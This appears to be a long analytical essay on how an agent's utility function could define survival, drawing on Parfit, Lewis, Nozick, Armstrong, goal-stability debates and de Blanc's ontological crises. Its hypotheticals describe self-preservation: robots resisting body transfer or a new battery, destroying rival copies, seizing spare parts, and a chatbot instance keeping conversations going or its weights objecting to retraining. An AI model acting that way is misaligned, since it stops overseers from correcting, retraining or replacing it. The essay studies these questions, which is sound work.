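Dai thought that the description design could not apply to people, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a pointer would be enough, because a goal can refer to "the individual in whom this goal is stored" without describing that individual. The commenter compared this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position in a file where some data begins. The same number would lead to the wrong data on another computer with different files, but it would still work if the whole computer were moved to another room.

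If the robot gradually replaces its battery, its arms, most of its program and eventually every part, the pointer still leads to the machine that contains it. The same is true after a merger, as long as the merged machine keeps the pointer.

Moving the program to a new body is harder. Before the move, the robot's pointer leads to the old body, so scrapping that body counts as death and the robot would resist the transfer. The copy in the new body has a pointer to that body, so it considers itself alive and would be glad of the transfer. If the technician makes two copies, each has a pointer to itself, and the dispute over the repair kit arises again.

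Another commenter asked what happens if the agent sits in the backpack of the person it is meant to care about, or works over the internet. If the robot's program runs on a distant server, a pointer to wherever the goal is stored leads to the server, and the robot's body is just equipment. A pointer also doesn't specify how much of the agent must survive. If a fault erased everything in the robot except its goal and whatever keeps it running, the pointer would still lead to a working machine.

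### Survival without identity

Philosophers debated these cases for people long before anyone tried to implement them in programs. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) remarks that nobody thinks the question "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer. He argues against the belief that people are different, and that any future person either is or is not the same person as me.

Parfit's main case is division. Suppose surgeons move your brain into another body, and the person who wakes up has your character and seems to remember your life. Most people would agree that you have survived. People have also survived the loss of half their brain, so you should survive if surgeons move one half and destroy the other. Now suppose they move each half into a body of its own, and both operations work. You can't be both of the people who wake up, since they are two people who could live separate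 lives. Nothing makes you one of them and not the other. But it is also odd to say that you died, since either half alone would have been enough for you to survive.

Parfit concludes that your relation to each of the two people who result from division contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even if neither of them is you. He compares regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles your years of life as death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run at the same time.

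On this view, psychological connectedness is most of what matters. Two stages of a life are connected if one remembers the other, carries out its intentions or shares its lasting traits. Connectedness comes in degrees and fades with time. Continuity needs only an unbroken chain of such links, so a person may be continuous with a distant successor who remembers nothing of them. Parfit imagines beings that reproduce by dividing, and says that one of them is as distant from a remote descendant as he himself is from his great-great-grandson.

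The robot could use this idea directly. Let c be its connectedness to a working successor, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Its utility function is then

U = the highest c of any successor in working order

or 0 if there is none. Suppose an overhaul raises the robot's chance of lasting the year from 0.80 to 0.95 but overwrites a tenth of its memories and habits. The overhaul is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the robot accepts it. If the overhaul overwrote half of them, it would be worth only 0.475, and the robot would refuse. New arms and batteries cost nothing by this rule. If the robot has such an overhaul every year, its connectedness to the original falls to about 0.35 after ten years and 0.04 after thirty, and there is no particular year in which it dies.

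The rule also applies to mergers. Parfit imagines two people fusing into one. The new person keeps the tastes and plans that don't conflict, while conflicting ones of equal strength cancel out. A Labour voter and a Conservative voter, for example, become a floating voter. He thinks only "the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death, since many people welcome treatments that alter their character. A robot could treat a merger as it treats an overhaul, and weigh what it would lose against any gain in safety.

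But Parfit's argument does not settle how to count two successors. The rule above counts only the better one, so a second copy is useful only as insurance. Adding the two values of c would also be consistent with his point that a double success is not a failure, but it would make two copies worth twice as much as one, and a robot with that utility function would want to fill the factory with copies of itself.

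It also matters how the successor came to be connected to the robot. In 1971, Parfit required the links to be causal, so a machine that resembled the robot by coincidence would not count. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) describes Parfit's view as accepting connectedness and continuity "with any cause", which would include sending the program to another body by radio.

### Two people who share a past

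David Lewis agreed with much of this but wanted to keep the common-sense belief that what matters in survival is identity. In a 1976 paper, he proposed that a person is a series of short-lived stages linked by the psychological relation that Parfit thought important. *Survival and Identity*, a set of notes on that paper, defines a person as a maximal group of such stages, meaning that no further linked stage can be added. After a division, each person who wakes up has stages linked to those before it, but not to the other person's. So there were two people all along, who shared every stage until the operation.

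Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, objected that this can give the wrong person what matters. Suppose one of the two dies soon after the operation and the other lives for years. Before the operation, the one who will die early has a present stage with the right links to the distant future, but that future belongs to the other person. Parfit also thought it strange to count an ordinary person as two because of something that will happen later, and compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. In the same way, the number of robots in the workshop today would depend on what the technician does next week.

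Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that two people who share a stage also share its thoughts, so they can't want survival for themselves alone, only jointly. The weak form of this desire is that at least one of them survives, and the strong form is that both do. Lewis thought that people have the weak desire. If one dies and the other lives for years, the survivor clearly has what matters, even though the strong desire is unsatisfied for both.

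Lewis gives an example that fits the robot well. Suppose a service periodically records your mind and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. He argues that if you would be fairly content with this, or bothered only by the new body, your desire to survive is mainly the weak one. A robot with the weak desire has a utility of 1 if any working robot has the right links to its present stage, and 0 otherwise, so it should make regular backups.

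The weak desire does not end the dispute over the repair kit, because it belongs to a stage that both robots share. After the copying they share no stages, and each can want its own survival.

Gradual change can also end a life on Lewis's account. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), he held that connectedness is necessary for identity as well as for what matters. If a body outlasts that connectedness, a different person later occupies it. After thirty overhauls, the robot in the workshop may be a different robot, in which case the one that went in for the first overhaul no longer exists, even though nothing ever broke down.

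### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, published in 1981, makes survival depend partly on which other candidates exist. A later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grew out of the earlier one, resembles it closely enough and continues it more closely than anything else does. If two candidates tie for closest, neither is the original.

The usual test is the ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one at a time while someone on shore collects the old ones. If the old planks rot, the repaired ship is the original. If someone builds a second ship from them, there are two candidates, one with the original's structure and history and the other with its material. If both have equally good claims to be the original, the original no longer exists, even though building the second ship did not change the repaired one.

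Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that the closest continuer theory denies that persons can divide but allows that human beings can. This could suggest that "person" is only a practical notion, which he disputes. A designer could accept a practical notion, but would still have to decide what makes one successor closer than another. The robot's utility function would be 1 if exactly one successor is closest, is close enough and is in working order, and 0 otherwise.

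The table compares these rules in three situations. In the first, the technician moves the robot's program into one new body, which has a 0.80 chance of lasting the year. In the second, the technician moves it into two new bodies, each with an independent 0.80 chance of lasting the year. In both cases, the old body is scrapped and the copies are exact. In the third, the robot is certain to be working after ten years of overhauls, each of which overwrites a tenth of its memories and habits.

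| What the robot wants | One new body | Two new bodies | Ten years of overhauls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest connectedness to a working successor | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| At least one of us survives | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 if 0.35 is enough for one life, otherwise 0 |
| All of us survive | 0.80 | 0.64 | The same |
| My closest continuer survives | 0.80 | 0 | 1 if the result is close enough, otherwise 0 |

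All four robots agree as long as there is one successor and it is an exact copy. A second body improves the chance of survival for two of them, reduces it for the robot that wants every successor to survive, and is fatal for the robot with the closest-continuer rule. That last robot would give up resources to have the second body destroyed before the program reached it, even though this would make no difference to the machine in the first body.

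Building a robot to follow Nozick's rule seems a poor design. The machine in the first body works equally well whether or not a similar machine is running next door, and it's hard to see why the robot should care so much about the difference. Parfit's argument from double success applies fully here. Nozick's rule is better for deciding which machine is the original than for deciding what a robot should try to bring about.

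### Whether selfishness has a correct definition

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong tried to define selfishness for agents that use updateless decision theory, and concluded that the term is only partially defined. "I value my own future happiness" determines what an agent should do in worlds where it has a single future. When the agent has copies, many conflicting utility functions are consistent with that statement.

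In Armstrong's example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two identical people, in separate rooms, on tails. Nobody knows how the coin landed. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should a selfish person pay for it?

One kind of selfish person thinks that, on heads, the single person created might have been somebody else. That leaves a 1/4 chance of never existing, which this person values at 0, a 1/4 chance of existing after heads and a 1/2 chance of existing after tails. At a price of £x, the coupon is worth

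¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

so this person will pay up to 2/3 of a pound, or about 67p. Another kind of selfish person sees no difference between existing and having an identical person exist instead. For that person the coupon is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

so 50p is the limit. Both people have consistent utility functions, and both act selfishly in everyday life. Armstrong considers it pointless to ask which of them is *really* selfish.

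Evolution may explain why people expect a single answer. Our ancestors never met copies of themselves. Whoever had their body the next day also remembered their life and was the person their choices affected most, so there was no selection pressure to distinguish these relations. On this account, the idea of a self, like a taste for food, is operating outside the conditions in which it evolved.

A reader objected that disagreement about unusual cases doesn't prove that there is no best answer. People who agree to call sparrows, crows and pigeons "birds" may argue when they first see a penguin, but one of them may still be right. This is a fair objection to the general form of Armstrong's argument. But people arguing about the penguin can look for further facts, such as its ancestry. After a division, Parfit can describe everything that happened to the brain, the bodies and the memories without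 settling the question of identity, and it is not clear what further fact could settle it.

Reflective stability does narrow the choice of definition. If an agent values its future versions but each copy will value only itself, the copies will be rivals, and the agent would do better to change its values before the copying. A utility function that values all copies equally avoids this. But stability can't identify the correct definition, because more than one utility function is stable. An unstable or reckless function also isn't always mistaken by its own standard. Armstrong mentions an agent that regards itself as a new person at every moment and places no value on the others. It would soon die, but its death would not be a loss under its utility function.

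The word "survival" is therefore undefined until the self is defined, but this isn't a gap in any finished agent, because a robot with a complete utility function will make definite choices about copies, mergers and overhauls, whether or not its designers thought about them. If they didn't, those choices will depend on incidental programming details, such as whether the designers identified the robot by a serial number or by a list of its habits.

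### Weights, instances and personas

Copying and division are routine for software. A chatbot's language model consists of weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Many instances can run at once from the same weights, each with its own conversation. Training and instructions also give the model a persona, the character it presents to users. If such a system valued its own survival, it could be valuing the survival of its weights, of a single instance or of its persona.

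| Event | Weights | Running instance | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation ends for good | Unchanged | Ends | Continues elsewhere |
| A user has the model play another character | Unchanged | Continues | Absent from that conversation |
| The developer replaces the model with a new one of the same character | No longer in use | All end | Continues |

A system that identified with a single instance would have a reason to keep a conversation going. One that identified with its weights would have no such reason, but might object to further training. One that identified with its persona could accept having all its weights replaced if the new model behaved the same way. Even once the self is defined, the system's designers would have to decide whether stored weights that nobody runs count as surviving.

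Parfit's and Nozick's rules give odd results when applied to instances of a model. Two instances of one model share their lasting traits but don't remember each other's conversations, so by Parfit's standard they are connected in one respect and not in another. By Nozick's rule, if a thousand equally close instances continue an earlier one, none of them is that instance. Pointers give odd results too, since "the system in which this goal is stored" refers to the weights if training put the goal there, but to one instance if the goal appears only in the text of its conversation.

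An agent that can modify itself might also define its self much more broadly. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, a forum essay, imagines a superintelligence that notices that its hardware, software and tasks are temporary. It decides that its real self is its striving to persist, recognises the same striving in people and other living things, and protects them as part of itself. The essay presents this as a hope and offers no evidence that any system would reason this way.

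One reader questioned the central step because seeing a feature of yourself in others doesn't make them part of you. There is also a problem with the essay's hope that the robot would protect people, since a robot that counted every striving thing as itself would have little reason to look after any particular one. It could let its own battery run out and most of its neighbours die, and still count as having survived as long as one striving thing, such as a beetle, was alive.

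## The view that the standard of survival need not stay fixed

Most of the agents described so far start with a utility function and run into problems when something around it changes. Nostalgebraist asked why a capable agent should have a fixed utility function at all. If it doesn't need one, an agent whose survival proxy has stopped working could revise its idea of survival, and would not need to defend the old idea or fake the proxy's reading.

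*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist's original post of June 2022, argues that an AI's abilities come from its routines rather than its goals. If an AI that wants paperclips also plays chess well, that is because of its chess routine, since wanting paperclips doesn't determine which piece to move. Nostalgebraist thinks the same is true of broader skills such as planning and proving theorems. Long chains of planning don't require a fixed goal either. Someone can enter a chess tournament to win money to rent a car to fetch milk without having one plan that covers the rest of their life. Nostalgebraist accepts Omohundro's argument that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

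Later that month, nostalgebraist added that values must change along with beliefs if those values are to be about anything in the world. A parent may claim to love a child unconditionally without ever having considered whether they would still love the child if a machine replaced the child's mind with Napoleon's. After considering it, the parent may decide that the love had conditions after all. The wish to survive seems similar. Most people have it for years before they hear of Parfit's surgeons, and what they wanted before then doesn't clearly settle what they should think about being divided in two.

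One reader preferred to say that the parent's love hadn't changed, only that the parent had learned to describe it more accurately. This difference matters for the robot. If its original standard implicitly covered the new battery, then resetting the alarm serves that standard. Otherwise, the robot has adopted a new standard, and we can't use the old one to tell whether it chose well.

### How an agent might adopt a new standard

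Quintin Pope, commenting on the original post, described how such a revision could work. In Pope's view, a learning system has many values, and training strengthened each one because it helped in some kind of situation. When the system eventually meets a situation that none of them handles well, its existing values give it a reason to adopt a new one.

Pope's example is a person with ordinary moral rules, such as not stealing and being kind, who has to choose a charity. The rules are little help, so the person considers classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. This principle offers a clear way to choose a charity, but it also applies to stealing, where it might override the older rule. The person therefore looks for cases in which the two conflict. They can then amend the new principle or limit it to the questions they needed it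 for, and if neither works they can reject it. Pope calls this a negotiation between values and thinks it is what people do when they do moral philosophy.

Suppose the robot has learned to keep its voltage above 11, keep its motors cool and finish its deliveries, and a technician fits the new battery overnight. Nothing the robot can do will now keep its voltage above 11. It considers a new standard of being as capable tomorrow as it is today, and checks this for conflicts with its existing values. The new standard might let it run an old battery down to 10 volts before an urgent delivery, so it applies the standard only to the new type of battery. It also considers valuing a silent alarm, but rejects the idea because it could then cut the wire to the bell, which would make it miss real faults and fail to finish its deliveries.

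The outcome could be different if the robot itself had to decide whether to fit the battery. While the old battery is in place, the robot's first value is working normally, and the robot can foresee a year of readings at 10 volts. If that value counts against those readings and nothing outweighs it, the robot will refuse the battery and never reach the situation that would have led it to revise its standard.

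Pope's account therefore requires values that leave gaps. A utility function has no gaps because it gives every outcome a number, even if some of the numbers are badly chosen. Pope expects trained systems to have gaps by default. This is plausible, since training can't cover every situation, but Pope offered a theory of how such systems learn and reported no experiment on one that had changed its own body.

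Pope also expects an agent to look for the new value that distorts its existing ones least, so each revision preserves most of what the agent cared about before. Over a long series of revisions, its values could still change a great deal, much as the robot's memories did over ten years of overhauls.

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes another way for values to change, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person might begin by disliking hunger, cold and pain, and come to see all three as threats to health. One reader objected that the broader value should remain only a means to the earlier ones, since someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute can still want exactly that after learning how the whole machine works. Ngo replied that few values are so precise. Most conflict with one another or leave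 cases undecided, so an agent has to choose between keeping them as they are, gaps included, and simplifying them, which would change them. On this account, the standard "a voltage above 11" should be hard to dislodge because it is perfectly clear, like the goal about the gear, while "in working order" is vague enough to need revising.

### Alice and the werewolf

Rob Bensinger answered nostalgebraist that goals probably do start out unstable, but tend to become stable. An agent whose goals keep changing is much like several agents with different goals fighting over the same resources. Bensinger imagines Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Alternatively, the two could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Either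 would be better than continually undoing each other's work.

Suppose the robot's standard of survival changes every night, so that it prefers the old battery one day and the new one the next. Each morning it swaps the batteries, and each swap has a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. On any day, the robot would do better by that day's standard if it could stop the swapping, even if it had to settle for the other battery. Bensinger therefore thinks that an agent doesn't need a stable goal to want stability, because its different stages will all agree that it should have one goal, even though they will disagree about which.

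The example is persuasive because Alice keeps changing back. A child who grows up to be a mathematician does not turn into a child again every month, so the two never fight over a switch. The child might still want to restrict what the adult can do, but most children don't try, and many look forward to having interests they can't yet understand. Bensinger's argument depends on each stage wanting its present goal satisfied at the expense of later ones, and the people in Nostalgebraist's examples don't seem to want that.

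Another commenter, TekhneMakre, gave a more cautious defence, arguing that an agent's actions must mostly push in the same direction to have large effects on the world. The larger the effects, the more the agent will look as if it is maximising something. TekhneMakre also argued that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any one goal lacks reflective stability, so it may rewrite how it makes decisions, and then nobody can predict what it will become. It might even come to have an overall goal. TekhneMakre admitted that the link between stability and having a goal was "very much not a theorem" and hoped that it was false.

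### Whether stable agents are more powerful

Bensinger's prediction depends on the claim that agents with stable goals tend to be more powerful. In a January 2024 review of *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the user 1a3orn described any general pull towards a fixed goal as "absolutely tiny, if at all present". 1a3orn objected that the argument for such a pull seemed to imply that people would automatically be strategic about their whole lives, which they plainly aren't, and that it ignored training data, which has a very large influence on what every existing AI system learns.

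Nostalgebraist had argued that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, have a fixed goal on top, in the form of a search procedure that their programmers added, but play quite well without it. Nostalgebraist had also argued that an agent that meant to reshape the whole world for one unchanging goal would give everyone else a reason to unite against it. Another commenter countered that even minds without fixed goals might choose to build minds that had them, because a mind with a fixed goal would make the most efficient use of the universe's resources.

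*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, argues that a narrow fixed goal is a handicap. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals without these burdens could overtake it. The essay predicts that goals will drift towards greater intelligence and more options, but not that this will be good for people. One reader pointed to ants, which thrive because they are closely suited to their surroundings, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat more intelligent ones.

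Selection in the robot workshop works against a badly chosen standard, whether or not that standard is stable. A robot that insists on a voltage above 11 keeps the old battery and has a 0.80 chance of surviving each year. One that revises its standard accepts the new battery and has a 0.95 chance. If there were a thousand of each, about 107 of the first kind and 599 of the second would be left after ten years. But a robot that had valued working order from the beginning would do just as well as the second kind without revising anything.

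"Powerful" also has two meanings in this dispute. Bensinger is right that an agent that keeps changing its goals is bound to be worse at achieving any one of them over a long period. It doesn't follow that the agent will be worse at surviving or at beating its rivals, and neither side measured this. The April 2026 essay lists findings that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping to the literal targets of their training through major changes in how they represented the world.

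### Where unstable agents settle

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* explains why TekhneMakre was cautious. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold. Suppose a robot accepts any plan that gives it at least a 0.75 chance of lasting the year. It would build another robot with the same rule, so it approves of its own way of deciding. But it would just as readily build a maximiser, because a maximiser's plans would also pass the threshold. The robot therefore lacks reflective stability, although nothing pushes it to change.

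*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* later supplied a theorem about agents whose choices depend only on the possible outcomes of their options and the probabilities of those outcomes. In the theorem, an agent has to appoint a successor before it knows what situation the successor will face. The theorem shows that, among these agents, expected utility maximisers, and only they, will always prefer a successor that acts as they would have acted.

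A robot that wants its chance of lasting the year to be as close as possible to 0.9 fails this test. Given a choice between 0.85 and 1, it takes 0.85. Suppose it must appoint a successor that will face the same choice in one of two equally likely workshops. A successor like itself would take 0.85 in both. The robot instead appoints one that would take 0.85 in the first workshop and 1 in the second, because the overall chance would then be 0.925, which is closer to 0.9.

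The theorem identifies the agents that would stay as they are. It doesn't show that other agents will turn into them, and Stuart Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* has an example of one that doesn't. The agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent must then choose between the other two. It wants its expected utility to be more than 4 and less than 6. Armstrong considers what it could decide in advance to do with each pair:

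| Actions left | First plan | Second plan | A maximiser's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 8.33 |

There are eight such plans if the agent doesn't choose at random. Only the first two in the table meet its target, and both are circular. Under the first, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, the kind of preference that sent Omohundro's traveller round in circles. No maximiser would choose this way, even though doing so meets the agent's target.

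With these numbers the agent could also wait to see which pair was left, take 5 if it was available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting can fail, because an agent left with 0 and 4 can't get above 4. It does better by rewriting itself in advance to follow one of the circular plans, which still average 5, so it modifies itself into something other than a maximiser. In the discussion, Armstrong described the design as highly unstable and likely to turn into something else very quickly.

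Armstrong's practical reason for considering such agents was that a maximiser may take extreme measures. A target range doesn't prevent such measures. A robot that aimed for a 0.9 chance of survival could seize every spare part in the workshop to make itself safe, then give itself a 0.1 chance of switching off.

Another post by Armstrong, *Closest stable alternative preferences*, is about where agents with unstable preferences end up. Armstrong accepts that they are under pressure to behave like maximisers, because otherwise they can lose resources for nothing. The pressure depends on how often this can happen, and ranges from none for an agent that makes one decision to a great deal for one that makes trillions of related decisions.

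Armstrong describes an agent that keeps its odd preferences but remembers its past choices, and departs from its preferences when following them would bring a loss and no gain. Suppose a robot prefers battery B to A, C to B and A to C, and pays a small fee for each exchange. If it starts with A, it will pay for B and then for C, but refuse to pay to get A back. If it starts with B, it will end up with A. Two robots with the same preferences can therefore end up with different batteries because they started with different ones.

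Armstrong also reports that an agent that nearly maximises one utility function may settle into maximising a different one. Similarly, a comment in the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that even if training did produce a mind with a fixed goal, that goal need not be the one the training rewarded. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, notes that a less advanced agent might want to preserve its preferences but not know how. So even if Bensinger is right that a robot with shifting standards will settle on one, that standard may not keep the robot in working order.

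Some writers doubt that stable agents end up maximising expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the most stable agents may violate the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. The essay draws on updateless decision theory, under which an agent may pay in the counterfactual mugging. The essay's suggestion needn't contradict the theorem. An agent that takes account of how a coin toss could have gone is considering more than its available options, and the theorem doesn't cover such agents.

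### Whether survival is an exception

People might change most of their goals and still want to survive, according to tailcalled. Paul K raised the cases of martyrs and people who starve themselves for a cause.

Hunger strikers are good evidence that survival doesn't always come first, but weaker evidence that the standard of survival can change. A hunger striker still gets hungry, at least for a time, and knows that not eating is dangerous. The proxy and the standard are both intact, but the striker has put something else above them. Nostalgebraist draws a similar line between values, which people can be argued out of, and biological drives, which they can resist but can't be argued out of.

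Some martyrs are a better example of a revised standard, though they may not have given up survival. Someone who expects to live on after the body dies has a different idea of survival, perhaps acquired through conversion as an adult. By that standard, a faithful death could be the safer choice. This example is much closer than a hunger strike to what nostalgebraist and Pope describe, and it concerns the goal that tailcalled thought least likely to change.

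Survival could also outlast other goals without being a fixed goal itself. TekhneMakre pointed out that a mind that keeps changing its aims will still pursue most of the things that are useful for nearly any aim, including staying alive. A child, a student and a mathematician have different aims, but they all need to eat. This would explain why the wish to survive persists through so many changes of aim, and why people sometimes give it up when a cause seems to require their death. It doesn't explain why people pull their hands off a hot stove, because they do that before they have had time to think about any goal.

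## Whether the old standard can be applied to the changed agent

An agent that judges a change by its current standard must be able to apply that standard to its successor and predict what the successor will do. The robot had little trouble with either when it considered the 10-volt battery, because the new battery was still a battery and the robot's program stayed almost the same. Suppose the workshop now offers it a body that runs on a hydrogen fuel cell, with a program far more capable than its own. If the robot's utility is 1 when "my battery is charged" is true and 0 otherwise, it has to work out what that statement means for a machine without a battery. It also has to judge a program that it can't fully understand.

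### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An agent is in an ontological crisis when its utility function refers to things that its new model of the world does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it no longer knows how to calculate its utility. An agent whose utility depends only on its sensor readings avoids the problem, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for what the designers care about.

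De Blanc's own solution is for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts and the model moves to a new state, which determines the probability of each sensor reading. Each action has a table T of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A holds the probabilities of the readings in each state.

The agent's utility function is defined on the states of its old model, but the agent now believes a new one. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. A second translation, ψ, goes from the old model to the new one.

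A good pair of translations lets each model imitate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction, and the same should work in the other direction. Each model should also predict the other's sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatches by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and infinite when the imitation rules out something that the original allows. The procedure makes this total as small as possible:

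Σ D(T_new ‖ ψ T_old φ) + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + Σ D(T_old ‖ φ T_new ψ) + D(A_old ‖ A_new ψ)

The sums run over the agent's actions and don't use the names of the states, so a translation depends only on how the states behave.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search started from random translations and improved them in small steps. Its ten runs got stuck at several different answers, and the best run gave the translation below. The last column is for a second goal, which is to stand in the third of the four old cells.

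| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third old cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to be at the right end still does. The agent that wanted to be in the third cell should now stand next to the right end, and it gets about half as much utility from standing in the middle. This is reasonable, though someone who valued the third cell because it was two steps from the left end would disagree.

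### A robot without a battery

The corridor was de Blanc's only test, but a model of the robot can be simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the robot's old model has two states, charged and flat. A work shift always leaves the battery flat, and a visit to the dock always leaves it charged. A lamp is green when the battery is charged and red when it is flat.

If the fuel cell's tank empties during a shift and fills at the dock, and the lamp shows green for full and red for empty, then translating "full" as "charged" and "empty" as "flat" makes the two models match perfectly, with every divergence zero. No other translation does as well. The robot can therefore count a full tank as survival even though "my battery" no longer refers to anything.

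Other designs produce ties between translations. Suppose the old robot had a main battery and a spare, with enough charge for only one of them. It could move the charge between them, and the lamp was green either way. Its utility was 1 when the main battery held the charge. The new body has two identical tanks and enough fuel for one. Matching either tank to the main battery fits perfectly, so the procedure doesn't determine which translation to use, even though the robot survives under one exactly when it fails to survive under the other.

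A better power supply causes a stranger problem. Suppose the robot from the first example could have a supply that never runs out, so that its new model has only one state. A loose contact makes the lamp show red 1% of the time. Let p be the probability that this single state translates as "charged". The part of de Blanc's total that depends on p is

−2.99 ln p − 2.01 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 2.99/5, or about 0.6. The permanently powered robot would therefore have a utility of 0.6 at every step. A robot with a tank that was full three quarters of the time would average 0.75, so the robot would turn down the supply that never fails. The low score arises because the single new state has to imitate both of the old ones, including the flat battery that follows every shift. If someone repaired the contact so that the lamp never showed red, the total would be infinite for every p and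 the procedure would give no answer at all.

These examples also keep the same lamp and actions. De Blanc assumes that an agent's sensors and motors are fixed, and leaves their replacement to future work. If the new body has a pressure gauge where the old one had a lamp, somebody must first decide which pressures correspond to green. The procedure therefore helps more with a new model of the same robot than with a new robot, which is the kind of change Paul K asked about.

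### How people avoid the problem

Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its utility function refers to them. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function then receives a list of particles instead of coins and returns an error, and the robot crashes.

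Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and mere matter, and a person can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently. Physics contains no such label. People keep the old model and consult physics when they need a better prediction, so they never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain or themselves. The robot could do the same by keeping the idea of a charged battery and adding a rule that a full tank counts as one. Dai doubts this approach will be enough in a future where people have many copies or merge into group minds.

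Dai also suggests that there may be no principled translation, since evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly. One commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations would be acceptable. The robot can have either problem, since two translations fit equally well for the twin tanks and none fits well for the permanent supply.

Another commenter proposed keeping the whole process by which the agent formed its old model of the world and judged value from it. The agent would then use that process to value new situations. This always gives an answer if the old process still runs, but the answer can be bad. The old robot would look for a battery in the new body, find none and conclude that it was dead.

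Whether the old utility function still applies after a modification can depend on the terms in which it is written. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when physicists revise their account of matter. Demski and Garrabrant would also like to know what happens when the high-level model itself changes. If a robot values being in working order, replacing its battery with a fuel cell changes only a detail, but if it values having a charged battery, the replacement removes what it values.

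### Concepts that are sure to carry over

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines which concepts an agent can count on finding again in another model. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different hidden variables. It proves that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if two conditions hold. The observations must be independent of each other once the first agent's variable is known, and each observation must be enough by itself to reveal that variable. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result. Temperature is the standard example. Any large piece of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once you know it, the details of one piece don't help you predict those of another.

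"Charged" could be such a variable for the robot. Suppose that either the lamp or the speed of the wheels is enough to show whether the battery is charged, and that once the robot knows this, neither gives it any more information about the other. If the robot then learned electrochemistry, its new model would be certain to contain something that determines whether the battery is charged. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this work a first answer to whether models that predict equally well must translate into each other.

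It covers only part of the robot's problem. Such variables don't always exist, and both models must agree about the observations. A new theory of the same battery can satisfy this requirement, but a new battery that reads 10 volts changes the observations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead defines a translation as a linear function that recovers the old model's features from the new model's. No such function exists if two courses of events look the same in the new model but differ in the old one. The permanent supply has this problem, because one new state has to stand for both charged and flat.

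A theorem that settled whether an old standard still has a meaning would have to cover changes of sensors as well as changes of model. It would also have to give conditions under which all acceptable translations rank the agent's options in the same order. Someone would then have to show that "in working order" meets those conditions. The twin tanks example already shows that de Blanc's criterion isn't enough for "my battery is charged".

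### Small mistakes about successors

Even if the robot has a standard that clearly applies to the new body, it has to predict how well each successor would do by that standard, and it will make mistakes. The theorem that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications assumes that the agent never makes such mistakes.

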